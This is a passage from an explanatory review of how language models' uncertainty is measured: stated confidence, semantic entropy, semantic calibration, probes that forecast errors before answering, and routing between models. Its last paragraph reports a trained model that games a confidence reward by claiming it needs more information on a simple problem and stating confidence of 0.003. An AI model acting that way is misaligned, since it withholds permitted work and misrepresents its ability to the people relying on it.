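Stated confidence ranks answers better than token probabilities computed after the bare question, but usually worse than those computed after the original prompt. Changing the prompt also raised the average token probability from 0.149 to 0.732, so a cut-off chosen with one prompt is useless with the other. In 8 of the 20 combinations, it changed which method had the better AUROC by more than chance could explain, and it changed which had the better ECE in 8.

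Most of the change came from the instruction. Asking for a short guess, without mentioning confidence, erased the advantage of stated confidence. One likely reason is that a bare question leaves the form of the reply open, so a short answer can have a low probability because the model would have written a full sentence. In a multiple-choice format, where the form is fixed, the same method always had the higher AUROC.

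Stated confidence also had a problem, since it barely distinguished right answers from plausible wrong ones. Kim and Kang put answers into the model's reply and let it write only the probability. On trivia questions, right answers got only 0.056 more confidence than plausible wrong answers to the same question, and in 46% of pairs the two got the same confidence. The dataset's main form of a right answer got 0.114 more than another accepted form of the same answer, about twice that difference. The models were not ignoring the answer, because answers of the wrong kind, borrowed from other questions, got only 0.18 on average.

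That result weakens the case for post-answer estimates more than the shifting token probabilities do. If a score hardly changes between a right and a wrong answer to the same question, it mostly reflects the model's judgement of the question, whether the model gives it before or after answering. The result applies to small models that had no special training in calibration and did not reason before answering, and Kim and Kang did not test closed models.

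Larger models' stated confidence may depend less on how it is requested. *Look It Up* (2025) asked GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet for their confidence on 100 questions, using two wordings of the request, and the two sets of scores correlated at 0.84 to 0.88. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) also found that larger models' stated confidence varied less with the wording. Neither result shows that the scores separate right from wrong answers any better. Size did not remove the problem for token probabilities, since Kim and Kang found the same shift in models of up to 72 billion parameters.

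They advise computing an answer's token probability with the prompt that produced it, and choosing any cut-off under the conditions in which it will be used. If the answer came from another source, the cut-off has to be set again using answers from that source, because a model gives its own answers higher token probabilities than answers written under another prompt.

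## The case for comparing several answers from the same model

The small models that Kim and Kang tested gave right answers barely higher confidence scores than plausible wrong ones when they scored one answer at a time. Asking the same question several times can reveal uncertainty that a single answer doesn't show. A model asked ten times for the capital of Australia may write Canberra every time, or it may switch between Canberra and Sydney. On this view, a model's uncertainty is how much the answers it would give vary in meaning, regardless of wording.

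*Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) introduced a measure of this spread called semantic entropy. Entropy is zero when one outcome has all the probability, and it rises as the probability spreads over more outcomes. Suppose a model asked for the capital of France writes "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy of these three strings is 0.94 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), the same as if the second string were "Rome". Semantic entropy merges the two Paris answers because they mean the same thing, which leaves probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and an entropy of 0.33 nats.

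### Calculating semantic entropy

The model first answers the question several times, with random sampling. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) drew ten answers at temperature 1.

A language model, often a much smaller one, then groups the answers by two-way entailment, putting two answers together if each implies the other. "October 1998" implies "1998" but not the reverse, so those answers go in separate groups. The grouping model receives the question along with each answer, because a single word such as "Paris" implies nothing alone. It compares each new answer with only one member of each existing group, on the assumption that the other members mean the same.

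The probability of a meaning c is the sum of the probabilities of all the strings that express it, and semantic entropy is the entropy of these sums:

SE(x) = −Σ P(c | x) ln P(c | x)

A model can write too many different answers to list, so semantic entropy has to be estimated from a sample. The simplest version, discrete semantic entropy, ignores token probabilities and uses the share of sampled answers with a given meaning as the probability of that meaning. It therefore works with commercial models that return only text, and Farquhar and colleagues found it performed about as well as the full version.

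Suppose that, of ten answers about Australia's capital, six mean Canberra, three mean Sydney and one means Melbourne. The discrete semantic entropy is

−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats

If the model worded all ten answers differently, the entropy over distinct strings would be ln 10, or about 2.30. It would be the same even if all ten were different ways of writing Canberra, but the semantic entropy would then be zero.

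A simpler score is the share of samples in the largest group, here 0.6. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models*, describe this majority agreement under the name "sampling repetition", alongside "sampling diversity", the number of distinct answers divided by the number of samples. The three scores can rank questions differently:

| Ten answers grouped by meaning | Share of largest group | Distinct meanings | Semantic entropy |
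|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 | 1 | 0 |
| 8, 1, 1 | 0.8 | 3 | 0.64 |
| 6, 4 | 0.6 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 6, 3, 1 | 0.6 | 3 | 0.90 |
| 6, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.6 | 5 | 1.23 |

Majority agreement is not affected by how the minority answers are divided. Semantic entropy accounts for that division but, like other measures of spread, cannot be assessed for calibration.

All these scores depend on the grouping. Kuhn and colleagues checked their grouping model against 300 answers they had labelled by hand, and it was right 92.7% of the time on trivia questions and 95.5% on questions about a passage. Some errors come from requiring too exact a match. When a model said that the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service "in 1998" in one sample and "on 1 October 1998" in two others, Farquhar and colleagues' method put these in separate groups and wrongly flagged the answer as unreliable. Grouping by meaning also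 can't merge different answers that are all correct, such as the composite numbers in Evans's example.

### How well spread predicts errors

Kuhn and colleagues sampled ten answers per question from OPT, an open 30-billion-parameter base model. On TriviaQA, the samples had 1.89 distinct meanings on average when the model's answer was right and 3.89 when it was wrong. Counting meanings gave an AUROC of 0.79, close to semantic entropy's 0.83. The gap was larger on CoQA, where the model answers from a passage, with 0.66 for counting and 0.77 for semantic entropy.

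In their larger test, Farquhar and colleagues used six instruction-tuned models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and five datasets covering trivia, general knowledge, biology, search queries and school mathematics. For each question, they graded one low-temperature answer as the model's best attempt and sampled ten more to compute the entropy. The table gives the average AUROC over the 30 combinations of model and dataset.

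| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| P(True), with graded examples in the prompt | 0.698 |
| Entropy without grouping by meaning | 0.691 |
| Classifier trained on hidden states | 0.687 |

The ungrouped version used the same ten samples, so grouping accounts for most of the gain of about 0.10. P(True) also used the sampled answers. It improved with model size, and Farquhar and colleagues thought it might become more competitive in very capable models. The models tested were from 2023, so the ranking may not hold for current ones.

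"Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy" describes many errors as confabulations, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. A model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes named the right variant of a protein and sometimes a wrong one, depending only on the random sampling. Repeating the question exposes errors like this, but not an error the model makes every time.

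Long answers need another step, because two biographies of the same person can differ by mentioning different facts. So Farquhar and colleagues split biographies written by GPT-4 into 150 factual claims and had a model write questions that each claim would answer. GPT-4 answered each question three more times, and the researchers averaged the semantic entropy across each claim's questions. This method detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was true.

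Agreement between samples is a better measure of uncertainty on some datasets than on others. Xia and colleagues drew 20 samples per question from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and found that semantic entropy was among the best methods on TriviaQA and on the word problems of GSM8K. It did poorly on SimpleQA, whose factual questions were chosen to be difficult for strong models. Stated confidence and P(True) had the best AUROC there, and rejecting the questions with the highest discrete semantic entropy did not raise accuracy on the rest. Xia and colleagues suggest that the method fails when the model is missing too much of the relevant knowledge.

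### A property of the question

Drawing the usual five to ten samples takes about five to ten times as much computation as answering once, and for a reasoning model each sample may include thousands of tokens of working. The entailment checks add little computation because the model that groups the answers can be small. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) uses a Bayesian estimate of semantic entropy that needs, on average, 41% fewer samples for the same performance.

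Semantic entropy is an uncertainty in Lin and colleagues' sense, and it depends only on the model, the prompt and the sampling rule. In the Canberra example, it is 0.90 whichever answer the user receives. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Kang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) likewise separates scores for a query from scores for a query-answer pair. But semantic entropy requires generated answers, so it lies between pre-answer and post-answer estimates. Majority agreement is closer to a post-answer estimate because it applies to one answer, Canberra.

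Farquhar and colleagues graded only one answer per question, so the AUROC of 0.790 shows how well semantic entropy ranks questions. It doesn't show that semantic entropy can tell a right answer from a wrong one to the same question. A good enough forecast made before answering could have ranked the questions equally well.

The spread also depends on the sampling settings. A higher temperature makes the answers more varied and less accurate, and Kuhn and colleagues got their best AUROC at a temperature of 0.5. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) describes a case where Qwen 0.5B, a very small model, answered a multiple-choice question with "D" at a token entropy of zero, while five samples gave D, A, B, D and C. If D had a probability above 0.999, as the paper reports for such answers, five samples from the same distribution would almost never include three other letters,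 so the samples must have come from different settings, such as a higher temperature or another prompt. Because the samples disagreed, the question went to a larger model, which answered it correctly, but the disagreement doesn't measure how uncertain the small model was when it wrote its original answer.

### Predicting the spread without sampling

If the question and the sampling rule determine the spread of answers, a probe might be able to estimate that spread without sampling. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, trained linear classifiers for this purpose. For each training question, they saved a hidden state from one answer, drew ten more answers and computed their semantic entropy. They then split the questions into high and low entropy, at the threshold that made the values within each group as similar as possible, and trained the probe to predict the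 group. Training requires samples but no correct answers, and the trained probe can be used without either.

One probe used the model's hidden state at the end of the answer, and the other used the hidden state at the last token of the question, before the model had generated anything. At the end of the answer, the probes predicted high or low entropy with an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.95, depending on the model and dataset. At the end of the question, they did only slightly worse. The hidden state therefore contains much of the information about how varied the answers will be before the model starts answering.

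A probe can do well on the biology dataset just by recognising the type of question, because many of the questions are yes-or-no and their answers can't have many different meanings. A second experiment gives better evidence that the probes respond to the model's uncertainty. When Kossen and colleagues added a passage containing the answer to each trivia question, the accuracy of Llama-2-7B rose from 26% to 78% and its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predictions fell too, although it had not been trained with such passages.

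Kossen and colleagues then tested whether the probes could detect wrong answers, and compared them with probes trained directly on correctness. On the kinds of questions used in training, the two did about equally well, with average differences of less than 3 percentage points of AUROC in either direction. On new datasets, the entropy probes did better by 2 to 11 points, depending on the model and the length of the answers. This may be because a probe trained on correctness learns which topics in its training data are hard for the model, which doesn't help on other data.

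Sampling several answers still detected errors better than the entropy probes, but it took about ten times as much computation. The main comparisons for short answers used the probe applied at the end of the answer. The evidence for the earlier probe is mostly that it predicts semantic entropy, which is only a proxy for correctness. Probes trained to predict success directly from the question are a separate method.

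*Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses a small network to predict a distribution instead of a single number. From the prompt's hidden state, the network predicts where the model's answers will fall in an embedding space. The width of this distribution gives an estimate of the model's uncertainty before it answers. After the model answers, the answer's density under the same distribution gives a score for that answer.

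### Why agreement might match accuracy

None of this explains why agreement among samples should be related to whether the answer is correct. A model could give the same answer in 70% of samples and be right on 20% or 95% of such questions. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apple, offers an explanation of why the rate of agreement often matches accuracy in base models.

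The definition of semantic calibration starts with a function B that sorts each possible text into a class. B can be any function, but in the main case it groups texts by meaning. The model's semantic confidence on a question is the probability of its most likely class, which is estimated as the share of sampled answers that fall in the largest class. The model is semantically calibrated if, among questions with a confidence of 0.7, the most likely answer is right 70% of the time, and likewise at every other level.

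Training a base model minimises cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the actual text. Suppose that on some set of questions the model has a semantic confidence of c, but its most likely answer is right only a fraction a of the time. One could adjust the model by multiplying the probability of every wording of that answer by e^τ, then rescaling all the probabilities so that they sum to one. The average loss on these questions would change by

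ln(1 − c + c·e^τ) − aτ

At τ = 0 this expression has a slope of c − a, so a slightly negative τ reduces the loss if the model is overconfident, and a slightly positive τ reduces it if the model is underconfident. No such adjustment helps when c equals a. With c = 0.7 and a = 0.6, the best adjustment lowers the confidence to 0.6 and reduces the loss by about 0.023 nats per question.

A model is locally loss-optimal with respect to a family of adjustments if none of them would lower its loss. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is semantically calibrated exactly when it is locally loss-optimal with respect to the family above, in which τ can differ for each level of confidence. The proof holds for any model, any set of questions and any function B. A more general version shows that a nearly calibrated model is also nearly locally loss-optimal, and vice versa.

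Under this equivalence, a real model is calibrated only if training has already found any such adjustment that would help. Nakkiran and colleagues conjecture that no adjustment a base model could easily learn would reduce its loss by much, since otherwise training would have missed an easy improvement. An earlier theorem supports this by showing that the best network of a given size can't be improved by adjustments that somewhat smaller networks can represent, but actual training may not find the best network.

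The remaining step is to work out which adjustments are easy for a model to make. A language model writes one token at a time, so it can't directly lower the probability of every sentence that means Canberra. It has to adjust each token's probability according to the answers that token is likely to lead to. The exact rule is to multiply each next-token probability by 1 + (e^τ − 1)g, then rescale the probabilities so they sum to 1. Here g is the probability that the finished answer will be in the top class if that token comes next. Because τ depends on the semantic confidence, the model must also estimate that confidence before it writes anything.

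Nakkiran and colleagues prove that, given these intermediate probabilities, a small circuit added to the model can compute the adjusted token probabilities. The adjustment is therefore easy to represent, but the proof doesn't show that the model will learn it during training, so this step is also only partly proved.

Together, the steps lead to the prediction that a base model should be semantically calibrated where it can easily learn to predict the distribution of its own answers from the question alone. This condition doesn't depend on which answer is correct, so researchers can test it without an answer key, although they need one to measure the calibration itself.

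If the theory is right, agreement among samples is most reliably calibrated on questions where the model could have predicted that agreement without sampling. When the model has to work out an answer, sampling provides information the model couldn't have predicted, but the theory gives no reason to think an answer that appears in 70% of samples has a 70% chance of being right.

### Tests on base and post-trained models

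Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 experiments on models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, mostly with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The questions came from TriviaQA, SimpleQA, GSM8K and OpenMathInstruct, which consists mainly of competition-level mathematics. The prompts asked for a word or phrase, a full sentence or, for mathematics, written reasoning followed by an answer (chain-of-thought). For each question, the researchers sampled 50 answers at temperature 1, grouped them by meaning and compared the largest group's share of the answers with whether that group's answer was right. They measured calibration with a smoothed version of ECE.

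Base models that answered directly were well calibrated in nearly all the experiments. Asking for a sentence instead of a word made little difference, which fits the theory, because the wording can change without changing the distribution of meanings. Even models with fewer than a billion parameters were well calibrated, and more accurate models were no better calibrated. A weak model can be calibrated if its answers disagree often enough to match its low accuracy.

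Many instruction-tuned models, however, were miscalibrated, usually because their samples agreed more often than they were right. The theory doesn't predict calibration after reinforcement learning, which rewards preferred or correct answers instead of minimising cross-entropy. The base model Mistral-7B and a version fine-tuned on example responses with cross-entropy loss were both fairly well calibrated. Calibration was much worse in a third version, which was trained further with direct preference optimisation (DPO) to raise the probability of preferred responses relative to rejected ones. The change of objective therefore seems to matter more than learning to follow instructions, though this comparison covers only one family of models.

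*From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) describes a possibly related change. Given a prompt such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", instruction-tuned models settle on one topic before their first output token. If something similar happens with factual questions, samples would agree more without being more accurate. But the experiment used only eight pairs of prompts, and none of the prompts had a right answer.

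Comparing samples from a post-trained model can still work well for ranking questions by how likely its answers are to be wrong. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 in Farquhar and colleagues' test of six models, all instruction-tuned.

Training may also restore calibration. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) proposes a reinforcement learning method that doesn't require the model to state its confidence. The method uses two rewards for a group of sampled answers. One rewards correct answers, and the other encourages the samples to agree more when they are correct.

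Even base models were poorly calibrated on the mathematics problems when they used chain-of-thought. The same models were well calibrated when they had to answer at once, so the mathematics itself isn't the cause. Calibration requires a model to be able to predict its final answer before it works through the problem. Models usually can't do this, which is why the working helps.

Base models using chain-of-thought were underconfident. If a model's reasoning leads to the right answer 60% of the time and to scattered wrong answers otherwise, the most common of 50 answers will almost always be right, although its share is only about 0.6. On GSM8K, the most common answer was right nearly every time, but its share of the samples was much lower. Instruction-tuned models using chain-of-thought were also underconfident on GSM8K, but overconfident on the harder OpenMathInstruct problems.

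To test the proposed cause more directly, Nakkiran and colleagues measured how easily models could learn to predict their own answers. They added a LoRA adapter (a small set of extra trainable weights) to each of five Qwen2.5 base models, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They trained each adapted model to give the original model's final answers to GSM8K questions without reasoning first, then measured how far its distribution of answers was from the original model's.

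Models with a small gap were well calibrated, unlike those with a large gap. This agrees with the theory, but there were only 15 combinations of model and response style, all on one dataset. Most of the large gaps came from chain-of-thought, so another effect of chain-of-thought could explain much of the pattern. It is harder to explain the 0.5-billion-parameter model that way, because it had both a large gap and poor calibration when it answered in sentences without chain-of-thought.

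### Limits of the theory

The theory concerns only the most likely answer. If a model says Canberra in 60% of samples and Sydney in 30%, the theory gives a reason to expect the 0.6 to be calibrated, but not the 0.3. Calibrating every share would require far more kinds of adjustment, and Nakkiran and colleagues think there are too many for a model to learn. A user who receives a single sampled answer may get a less common one, whose share the theory doesn't cover.

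The theory also doesn't cover confidence that a model states in words, or how well agreement separates right answers from wrong ones, which calibration doesn't guarantee. It gives no reason to expect calibration in post-trained models or with chain-of-thought, but doesn't rule it out.

Nakkiran and colleagues tested only four datasets, all with answers that could be reduced to something short, such as a name or a number. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) examines long scientific answers with several dependent steps, using base, instruction-tuned and reasoning models.

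Finally, the theory strictly requires the test questions and answers to come from the same distribution as the model's training data. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that pretraining data is broad enough for ordinary trivia and mathematics to meet this requirement approximately. They expect the theory to fail on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, where the samples may all agree on a wrong answer.

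## The case for reading the model before it answers

Kossen and colleagues' probes used a model's hidden state at the end of the question to estimate how varied its answers would be. Other researchers argue that this hidden state also shows whether the model will answer correctly. If they are right, a system can use it to choose, before generating an answer, whether to look up documents, allow more reasoning, pass the question to a stronger model or decline to answer. The hidden state comes from the single pass over the question that the model needs for answering anyway, while each token of an answer takes another pass. On the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, Chen and colleagues computed a pre-answer score in 0.3 seconds per question, while scores that required an answer took between 10 and 181 seconds.

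Kadavath and colleagues' P(IK) was an early estimate, made before a model answers, of whether it will answer correctly, but it required retraining the whole model. Several later methods leave the model unchanged and add only a probe or a prompt.

### A direction that separates right from wrong

Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, used a very simple probe. They gave a model many questions, saved its hidden state at the last token of each one, then let it answer at temperature 0 and graded the answers. They averaged the hidden states for the questions it got right (μ_true) and for those it got wrong (μ_false). The difference between these averages, w = μ_true − μ_false, is a direction in the space of hidden states. A new question with hidden state h gets the score

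score(h) = (h − μ) · w / ‖w‖

where μ is the midpoint between the two averages. Suppose hidden states had only two numbers, with averages of (3, 1) for right answers and (1, 1) for wrong ones. Then w is (2, 0), μ is (2, 1), and a question at (2.5, 4) scores 0.5. Its second number makes no difference, because the two groups have the same average there.

They tested six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. For each model, they used 10,000 trivia questions to choose the layer. The AUROC was low in early layers and levelled off around the middle of the network. They then learned the direction from other TriviaQA questions and applied it unchanged to five more datasets. The table gives AUROCs, averaged over the six models, for the direction, the percentage confidence that the models stated, and an assessor, which predicts success from the question's text without using the model's hidden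 states.

| Test questions | Direction | Assessor | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Countries of cities | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| GSM8K | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

On trivia, where both predictors had training data, the assessor was better than the direction, and a more flexible assessor built from decision trees beat the direction for all six models. On new factual datasets, the assessors lost most of their accuracy, but the direction did not. A text-based predictor can learn which trivia topics are hard, but this knowledge is of little use for questions about when a wrestler was born. There were exceptions to the direction's advantage, such as arithmetic, where the 70-billion-parameter Llama model's stated confidence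 had an AUROC of 0.91, compared with 0.84 for its direction.

No method worked on GSM8K. The direction's AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.60 for every model, and training on more trivia questions did not help. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that models represent factual and mathematical correctness differently, but the same direction did well on simple arithmetic, so the difficulty seems to lie in problems with several steps. The models also solved only 11% to 44% of the GSM8K problems. Li and colleagues found that one of them, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, solves 89% when told to reason step by step, so the models probably had little room to write out their working in this test.

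Finding the direction takes little training data. About 160 graded questions gave robust results, and 2,560 worked as well as the full set of 48,540. Larger models needed fewer questions.

A good ranking did not always give a usable cut-off. On the questions about cities, the direction for Ministral 8B had an AUROC of 0.84, but a cut-off chosen on trivia classified only 50% of cases correctly. Learning both the direction and the cut-off from questions about cities raised accuracy to 77%.

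The scores seem to be higher when the subject of a question is more familiar. Among the birth-year questions that Mistral 7B got right, those about Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein had the highest scores. Some models replied "I don't know" although the prompt demanded an answer, and those questions had even lower scores than the ones they got wrong. Directions learned from the narrower datasets were mostly at right angles to one another, so a probe trained on one subject may pick up cues that work only for that subject.

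Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, had less success in predicting errors. They trained linear probes on the hidden state of Llama-3.1-8B at the last token of the prompt, to predict which answer the model would choose after writing an explanation. When a probe was confident enough, their system returned its prediction and skipped the explanation. Across 27 text classification datasets, this reduced inference computation by 65% on average, and accuracy never fell by more than 1.4%. Similar probes could often predict whether the model would refuse a request, but not whether its answer to a multiple-choice question would be wrong. Ashok and May attribute this to the model lacking the knowledge needed to judge. A probe can therefore predict a model's answer even when it can't predict whether that answer will be right. Errors may be easier to predict on open-ended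 questions, because a model that doesn't recognise the subject will rarely guess the right answer.

### Mathematics and code

A probe trained on trivia may do badly on mathematics because its training data included none. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, trained linear probes on mathematics and programming problems. One target was the model's success rate, the share of its sampled answers that are right. *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing* (2026) uses the complement, the probability that an answer sampled from the model will be wrong.

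Lugoloobi and colleagues tested whether such a probe measures what is hard for the model or only what is hard for people. They used about 4,000 problems from an American school mathematics competition, each with a difficulty rating based on students' results. They predicted both the human rating and the model's success rate from the same hidden states. They scored the predictions by rank correlation, which is 1 if the predicted order matches the actual order exactly and 0 if the two are unrelated.

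The probes predicted human difficulty with a correlation of 0.83 to 0.87. For the models' own success rates, the correlation was 0.64 for two small Qwen models specialised in mathematics. For GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, it fell from 0.58 to 0.40 as the reasoning setting went from low to high. Part of the gap between the models may come from noisier estimates of GPT-OSS's success rates, because the researchers drew 50 answers per problem from the Qwen models but 5 from GPT-OSS. If the true success rate is 0.6, the estimate has a standard error of 0.07 with 50 answers and 0.22 with 5.

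At every reasoning setting, the forecast of success still predicted GPT-OSS's failures better than human difficulty ratings did, so it was more than a copy of those ratings. Its correlation with them fell from about 0.65 at the low setting to 0.45 at the high one, as the model solved more of the problems that students find hard. GPT-OSS wrote longer reasoning on such problems even when it solved them reliably, so the length of its reasoning was a poor guide to its chance of failure. These results don't show whether another model could have made the same forecasts.

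Success also depends on how the system picks its answer. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained separate probes to predict whether the greedy answer would be right and whether the most common of five sampled answers would be. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the average AUROC over three mathematics datasets was 0.84 for greedy answers and 0.76 for majority answers. They suggest that greedy decoding makes the target less noisy. However, most of the difference comes from one dataset, which has only 30 test problems from the AIME, a hard competition. On the MATH dataset, which has 5,000 test problems, the AUROC was 0.837 for greedy answers and 0.838 for majority answers.

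Their finding that longer reasoning makes success harder to forecast looks stronger than it is because of the same 30 AIME problems. For GPT-OSS, the average AUROC fell from 0.78 at the low reasoning setting to 0.64 at the high one, while accuracy rose. On MATH it didn't fall (0.848 and 0.855). On AIME it fell from 0.73 to 0.38, but at the high setting the model got only one or two of the 30 problems wrong, too few for a meaningful AUROC. The drop from 0.79 to 0.69 on the school competition problems is better evidence because it is based on nearly 3,000 test cases.

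Probes trained and tested on GSM8K had AUROCs of 0.63 to 0.77, depending on the model. Even probes trained on MATH reached 0.69 to 0.73 on GSM8K for six of the seven model settings tested. So a model's state after reading a word problem contains information about whether it will answer correctly, although a direction learned from trivia doesn't capture it.

For code, the probes predicted whether any of five sampled programs would pass the tests of LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. Their AUROCs were 0.90 and 0.91 for two small Qwen coding models. But a predictor that used only word frequencies in the problem had 0.84 to 0.86, so most of what the probes detected was available from the text. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) controls for one cue in the text, prompt length, which alone predicted success better than chance on 444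 LiveCodeBench tasks. The study fitted a linear regression on prompt length for each of the 2,560 numbers in the hidden state and removed the part that length explained. This control doesn't cover other cues, such as the topic of the problem.

### Choosing which model should answer

Lugoloobi and colleagues used their forecasts for routing, which means sending each question to one of several models. Their pool had five options: two 7-billion-parameter models and GPT-OSS-20B at three reasoning settings. Each option i has its own probe, which forecasts a probability of success p_i(x) on question x, and an average cost c_i, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The router picks the option with the highest value of

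p_i(x) − λc_i

where λ sets how much the user cares about cost. Suppose a cheap model has a forecast of 0.80 and a cost of 0.1, and an expensive one has 0.95 and 1. With λ = 0.1, the values are 0.79 and 0.85, so the expensive model gets the question. With λ = 0.2, they are 0.78 and 0.75, and the cheap model gets it.

| Strategy on MATH | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, high reasoning | 92.0% | $40.00 |
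| GPT-OSS-20B, medium reasoning | 91.4% | $11.78 |
| Router, λ = 0.2 | 91.7% | $10.35 |
| Router, λ = 0 | 93.0% | $28.37 |
| Router with perfect forecasts | 95.7% | $6.37 |

Lugoloobi and colleagues report that routing matches the strongest option at about 70% lower cost. When they included the cost of reading each question with every model, the router still reached 92.1% accuracy for $12.56. But using medium reasoning for every problem achieves most of this saving without any forecasts. At λ = 0.2, the router is 12% cheaper and 0.3 points more accurate than that policy. The result at λ = 0 is arguably more impressive, because the router is more accurate than any single option and costs 29% less than the most expensive one. The last row of the table shows how much the router could gain from better forecasts.

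A router can also use agreement among sampled answers, but it must then generate five answers with every option before choosing an option. This approach was 92.4% accurate and cost $77.88, while the probe router was 92.8% accurate and cost $20.46.

The gains varied between datasets. On the 30 problems of AIME 2025, the router matched the best option's 93.3% accuracy for $1.15 instead of $1.75, a saving of about a third (the paper reports 37%). On GSM8K, it gained nothing, because the small Qwen mathematics model alone got 94.5% right for $0.43, while matching that with the router cost $0.47. These comparisons use values of λ picked from a range after the results were known, whereas a real user would have to set λ in advance.

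### A score that needs no training

All these probes require graded answers from the model in question, but Chen and colleagues' method, Internal Confidence, does not. It uses the yes-or-no prompt described above and computes a score as follows.

1. Take the hidden state at the last token and last layer, and apply the model's usual last step to get a raw score for "Yes" and one for "No".
2. Convert the two scores into a probability, P(Yes) = e^y / (e^y + e^n). Raw scores of 2 and 1 give 0.73.
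3. Do the same with the hidden states at earlier layers and at the last few tokens of the prompt, which gives a grid of P(Yes) values.
4. Average the grid, with weights that shrink with distance from the last layer and last token.

The weight at distance d is proportional to exp(−αd²), and Chen and colleagues set α to 1. The last layer therefore gets 72% of the weight, the layer before it 27% and the one before that 1%. The same rule applies across tokens, so the last layer's hidden state at the last token contributes about half of the total score.

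They average over several positions because the final one is often not the best. When they computed P(Yes) for Llama-3.1-8B across layers and tokens on GSM8K, a slightly earlier position most clearly separated the questions the model could answer from those it couldn't. Finding the best position requires graded questions, so they fixed the centre of the average at the final position and included its neighbours.

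Averaged over TriviaQA, science questions (SciQ) and GSM8K, Internal Confidence had an AUROC of 0.67 for Qwen2.5-14B, compared with 0.61 for P(Yes) at the final position alone. For Llama-3.1-8B the figures were 0.64 and 0.56, but for the smaller Phi-3.8B both were 0.60. Scores based on the probability the model assigned to the question's words did not exceed 0.60 for any of the three models. Chen and colleagues' results don't support their claim that Internal Confidence is consistently better calibrated. For Phi-3.8B, its average ECE was 0.127, compared with 0.075 for the final P(Yes).

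The default setting fails on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. The final P(Yes) had an AUROC of 0.40 for Phi and 0.43 for Llama, which is worse than chance, so it tended to be higher for questions the models got wrong than for those they got right. Chen and colleagues used 100 graded questions to move the centre to a middle layer, and Internal Confidence then reached 0.56 for Phi and 0.63 for Llama.

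Many scores that use the answer are more accurate. The table compares Internal Confidence with the probability of the generated answer, both for Qwen2.5-14B.

| Dataset | Internal Confidence | Time | Answer probability | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.719 | 0.2 s | 0.769 | 2.5 s |
| SciQ | 0.626 | 0.2 s | 0.703 | 3.9 s |
| GSM8K | 0.668 | 0.3 s | 0.685 | 25.1 s |

On GSM8K, Internal Confidence beat the other seven answer-based scores tested, including semantic entropy at 0.600. On TriviaQA, it beat only P(True).

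Chen and colleagues then used the score to decide when a model needs help. In one test, Phi-3.8B answered trivia questions from memory if its Internal Confidence was above a threshold, and otherwise received web search results along with the question. In the other, questions on which Phi had low confidence went to Llama-3.1-8B. Raising the threshold means more searches or more calls to the larger model, but usually improves accuracy. Each test had a threshold that avoided some of these searches or calls without lowering accuracy. The score needs no training, but a user would need graded questions to find that threshold.

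### Training a model to state its confidence first

Models can also learn to write a forecast. Li and colleagues propose CoCA (co-optimised confidence and answers), which uses reinforcement learning to train a model to write its confidence as a number between 0 and 1 and then its answer. They argue that a predictor trained on a fixed set of graded answers becomes outdated as the model changes, so the model should learn to forecast and answer at the same time.

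CoCA builds on group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common training method for reasoning models. The model samples a group of responses to each question, and training makes the responses with above-average rewards more likely. In CoCA, each response earns two rewards. The answer gets 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The confidence s gets

−(s − p̂)²

where p̂ is the share of right answers in the group. If six of eight answers are right, p̂ is 0.75. A response that states 0.9 then gets −0.0225 and one that states 0.5 gets −0.0625, whether or not their own answers are right. This differs from Damani and colleagues' RLCR, which compares the stated confidence with the correctness of the one answer it follows.

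The two rewards also affect different parts of the response. Training normalizes each reward separately by subtracting the group's average and dividing by the group's standard deviation. The normalized confidence reward changes only the probabilities of the tokens that state the confidence, and the normalized answer reward changes only those of the answer tokens. When Li and colleagues instead applied both rewards to the whole response, the AUROC on programming problems fell from 0.74 to 0.52. On mathematics, the training domain, this did slightly better, with an ECE of 0.09 instead of 0.12.

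Training has to reward correct answers throughout. In another experiment, Li and colleagues trained a model first for accuracy and then only for confidence. The model learned to reply that it needed more information, even to a simple vector problem, and to state a confidence such as 0.003. Tan and colleagues analysed this kind of confidence reward hacking.

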